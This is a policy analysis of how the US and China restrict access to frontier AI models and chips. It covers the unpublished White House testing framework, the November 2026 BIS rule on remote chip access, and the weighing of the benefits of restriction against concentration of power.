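The United States still has no published rule for deciding who may use a frontier model. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

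Two other efforts concern safety more than access. Six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering whether to make developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

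Export rules for model weights have loosened. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The government could still send a developer another letter like Lutnick's, but its standing rules now cover compute in detail and weights hardly at all, even though a leak of weights is the hardest failure to repair.

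### The November rule on remote access to chips

American export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

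The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

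A large amount means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, close to TechCrunch's estimate of 750. That is less than 1/2,000 of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

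Suppose a Japanese company has a data centre with 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer. The Chinese share has a TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. If the developer later wants 800, its share would rise to 12.7 million, and the Japanese company would need an American licence for chips it already owns. Dividing the 800 between two sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the sites share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

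A second part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Department can add more countries. The rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

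### Why the chip rule will be hard to enforce

The licence requirement for data centres depends on what the exporter knows. National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including each customer's direct and indirect owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. This test is reasonable for honest data centres, but it gives dishonest ones a reason to put another company between themselves and a Chinese customer. The rule covers such indirect access, but enforcing it depends on someone discovering the arrangement.

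A customer's use of the chips can also change after delivery. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show people. A data centre operator has to file with BIS to use this exemption but may not be able to tell whether the customer is recommending videos or training a frontier model.

Small, separate sites are another way around the rule. Fifteen unlinked data centres could each rent out 700 H100s, for a total of 10,500, and none would cross the threshold. They would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs chips that exchange data quickly. But developers use most of their compute for experiments, and many of those can run separately.

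BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Operators may worry that applying would mean admitting an earlier violation, so the claim could discourage the disclosures that BIS needs.

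The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. BIS will have to interpret terms that other officials chose.

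Even if enforcement is imperfect, the rule will probably make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting it off, because renting through intermediaries costs more than renting openly and a large data centre is hard to hide. In the earlier model of a lead, followers would then close the gap more slowly, but the effect on the lag would take a year or more to become clear.

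### China considers limits of its own

China may also restrict its best models. Business Standard reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to ban exports of their most capable systems. It cited a Reuters report that officials also wanted to limit who could invest in related start-ups. Chinese legal scholars had discussed a law that would let the government limit a frontier system to domestic users or keep it from the public altogether.

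These were discussions, and Chinese developers kept publishing strong models afterwards, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's stricter conditions for publishing weights are company policy.

Chinese limits on publishing models would make American restrictions more effective. An American restriction on use works only until a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model. If China stopped publishing its best models, open models would fall further behind, and both governments could keep dangerous capabilities from criminals for longer. Neither would have to trust the other much, since anyone can see whether a model is available for download. But both governments would also gain more control over who benefits from AI, and countries that build no frontier models would lose their main alternative to restricted ones.

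### The case for restriction

Misuse is the most direct reason to restrict access, since a developer that sells to everyone will sell to some criminals. Safeguards reduce this risk on a hosted model, but users can remove them from an open one. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on government control of AI, Leicht expects security officials to question hosted models too, asking, for instance, whether someone will bypass the safeguards, and to find the developers' answers unsatisfying. A developer can honestly say only that a successful attack is unlikely or would take time.

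Theft is a reason to restrict access to model weights and the research behind them. Clayton has called espionage by companies and states a reality that AI developers must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He cited an OpenAI employee whom the FBI charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and Clayton didn't say a state was involved. This is an argument for better security inside the companies, because refusing foreign customers wouldn't stop an employee from hiding a recording device.

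Restricting access also gives defenders time, and a government can secure more of it than one developer can. If two developers have the same capability and one restricts access, the other can end the defenders' head start by selling to everyone, but a government can make both wait. It can also require them to use the delay to help hospitals and power companies, which a developer might otherwise neglect because they are difficult customers.

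Even restrictions that work for only a few months help if the government has a plan to repair flaws in that time. Without a plan, the time can easily go to waste, as Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws shows.

### Control by a few firms and officials

Restriction gives power to whoever decides on the exceptions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected in June that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The unpublished framework also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a test whose rules only their competitors know. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework while most open-source developers have not.

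Beyond favouritism, Leicht worries that a state could use the most advanced AI to keep control of AI, by monitoring chips, watching developers who are catching up, and pushing its own systems further ahead. Earlier governments, by contrast, couldn't use the printing press to stop others from printing. If he is right, a state could create the long lag its restrictions depend on, and the restrictions could last long after the original danger had passed.

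He still considers government control almost inevitable, because the risks are real and the companies depend on the government's goodwill. So he wants to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This seems better than opposing all restriction, since the events of June suggest that a government will act even if it lacks proper procedures.

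Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security risks of frontier models. It would have emergency powers designed for AI and proportionate remedies, so that officials would have options between doing nothing and shutting a model off. One objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser answers that capture is easier without one, citing June, when a private company's unverified claim led to a worldwide shut-off. His answer is convincing about June, but Congress would have to create the agency, and a badly designed one could make arbitrary decisions permanent.

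The Stimson Center, an American think tank, objects to restriction more generally. Its *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from securing computer systems. The administration has proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the agency that protects American infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Stimson Center also expects open models to catch up within a year, so any protection from restriction will be temporary.

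The two approaches can still work together, because limiting access costs the government little and gives people time to secure their systems. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its criticism applies best to a government that restricts models while cutting spending on security, which is roughly what the United States has done.

### Allies and rivals look elsewhere

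The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. The Indian newspaper Mint saw it as the point at which American controls moved from chips to models, and noted the paradox that foreign talent had helped build the American lead. Business Standard wrote that most past trade restrictions justified on security grounds were really protectionism, but that it was too soon to say the same about AI.

European countries have few substitutes of their own. Business Standard observes that France's Mistral, the leading European developer, has lost a lot of ground. European governments also need access to American models to test them, as Britain's AISI does. If the unpublished framework forbids sharing new models with foreign governments, those in Europe may have to rely on American assurances about the risks.

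An ally that fears another shut-off has a reason to choose a weaker model that nobody can take away. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a month to a foreign hospital, a downloaded Chinese model is worth 85, and suddenly losing the American model would cost the hospital 300. The hospital should choose the Chinese model if it thinks the chance of a shut-off is above 5% a month. The 18-day shut-off in June may therefore have hurt American developers more through lost trust than through lost sales.

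The chip rule has similar effects. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore is assessing a rule that could end the region's boom in data centres. Local companies have to apply for a new country licence to build there, but American companies don't. Singapore may reasonably suspect that the rule protects American business as well as security.

Chip controls also push rivals towards self-sufficiency, as Ding warned. A Chinese developer that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips becomes a reliable customer for Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse. The controls still have some use, because building an advanced chip industry takes years.

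Foreign open models can also fill the gap that American restrictions leave. Kimi K3, for example, appeared less than three weeks after Fable 5 returned. David Sacks warned in response that the rest of the world won't follow American rules. When foreign models fill the gap, an American limit on use mostly inconveniences people who prefer American models, including defenders.

### A checklist applied to two cases

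The table applies seven questions to two hypothetical capabilities. In the first, American models can find and exploit a new class of software flaw four months before open models can. In the second, one developer's model can solve mathematical problems whose solutions make some encryption much weaker, and nobody knows of another model that comes close.

| Question | Four months ahead of open models | No follower in sight |
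|---|---|---|
| What should the state restrict? | Use of the dangerous capability | Use of the capability and possession of the weights |
| Will every supplier obey? | Probably, if they are all domestic | Yes, if the only supplier is domestic |
| How much time will be left once the limit applies? | Two to three months | Unknown, perhaps years |
| What would a leak cost? | The rest of the four months | Perhaps the whole lead |
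| What can defenders do meanwhile? | Patch widely used software | Replace the weak encryption |
| Who loses access, and what will they use instead? | Foreign and unvetted users, who can wait or use older models | The same users, who have no equivalent |
| Who can overturn the decision? | An official outside the agency that made it, within days | Courts and the legislature, with advice from outside testers |

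In the first case, limiting use is worthwhile only if the government acts quickly. Suppose it takes a month to confirm the danger and two weeks to vet the first defenders, which leaves two and a half months before open models catch up. If defenders with access fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, they will fix 58% in that time. At the much slower rate estimated for open-source software, they will fix 18%. The government should therefore spend at least as much effort on repairs as on vetting.

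The limit should cover only the dangerous capability and expire after four months, or earlier if an open model passes the same test. Sorting users by nationality would add little, because the aim is to keep the capability from criminals, and many defenders are foreign. New chip controls would come far too late. If the government needs six months to write a rule, it should leave the matter to the developers' own access programmes.

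The second case justifies a longer restriction, because the conditions about suppliers, lag and equivalents all hold. Protecting the weights is most urgent, since one theft could give a rival years of progress. The government should also provide replacements for the weak encryption to allies, and preferably to rivals. Without them, a state that fears for its communications and nuclear command may consider a preventive attack.

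But a restriction is also most open to abuse in this case. Customers who are refused cannot get the capability elsewhere, and officials could use it against political opponents as well as foreign spies. The restriction should therefore lapse after a fixed period, such as six months, unless the legislature renews it. People outside the intelligence agencies should also be able to test the model and see the list of users.

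The government should also doubt the claim that no other developer is close to catching up, because developers don't announce everything their internal models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, made their encryption discoveries separately. If a second developer turns out to have the capability, especially one abroad, the government should stop planning for years of exclusive control and estimate how many months of it are left.
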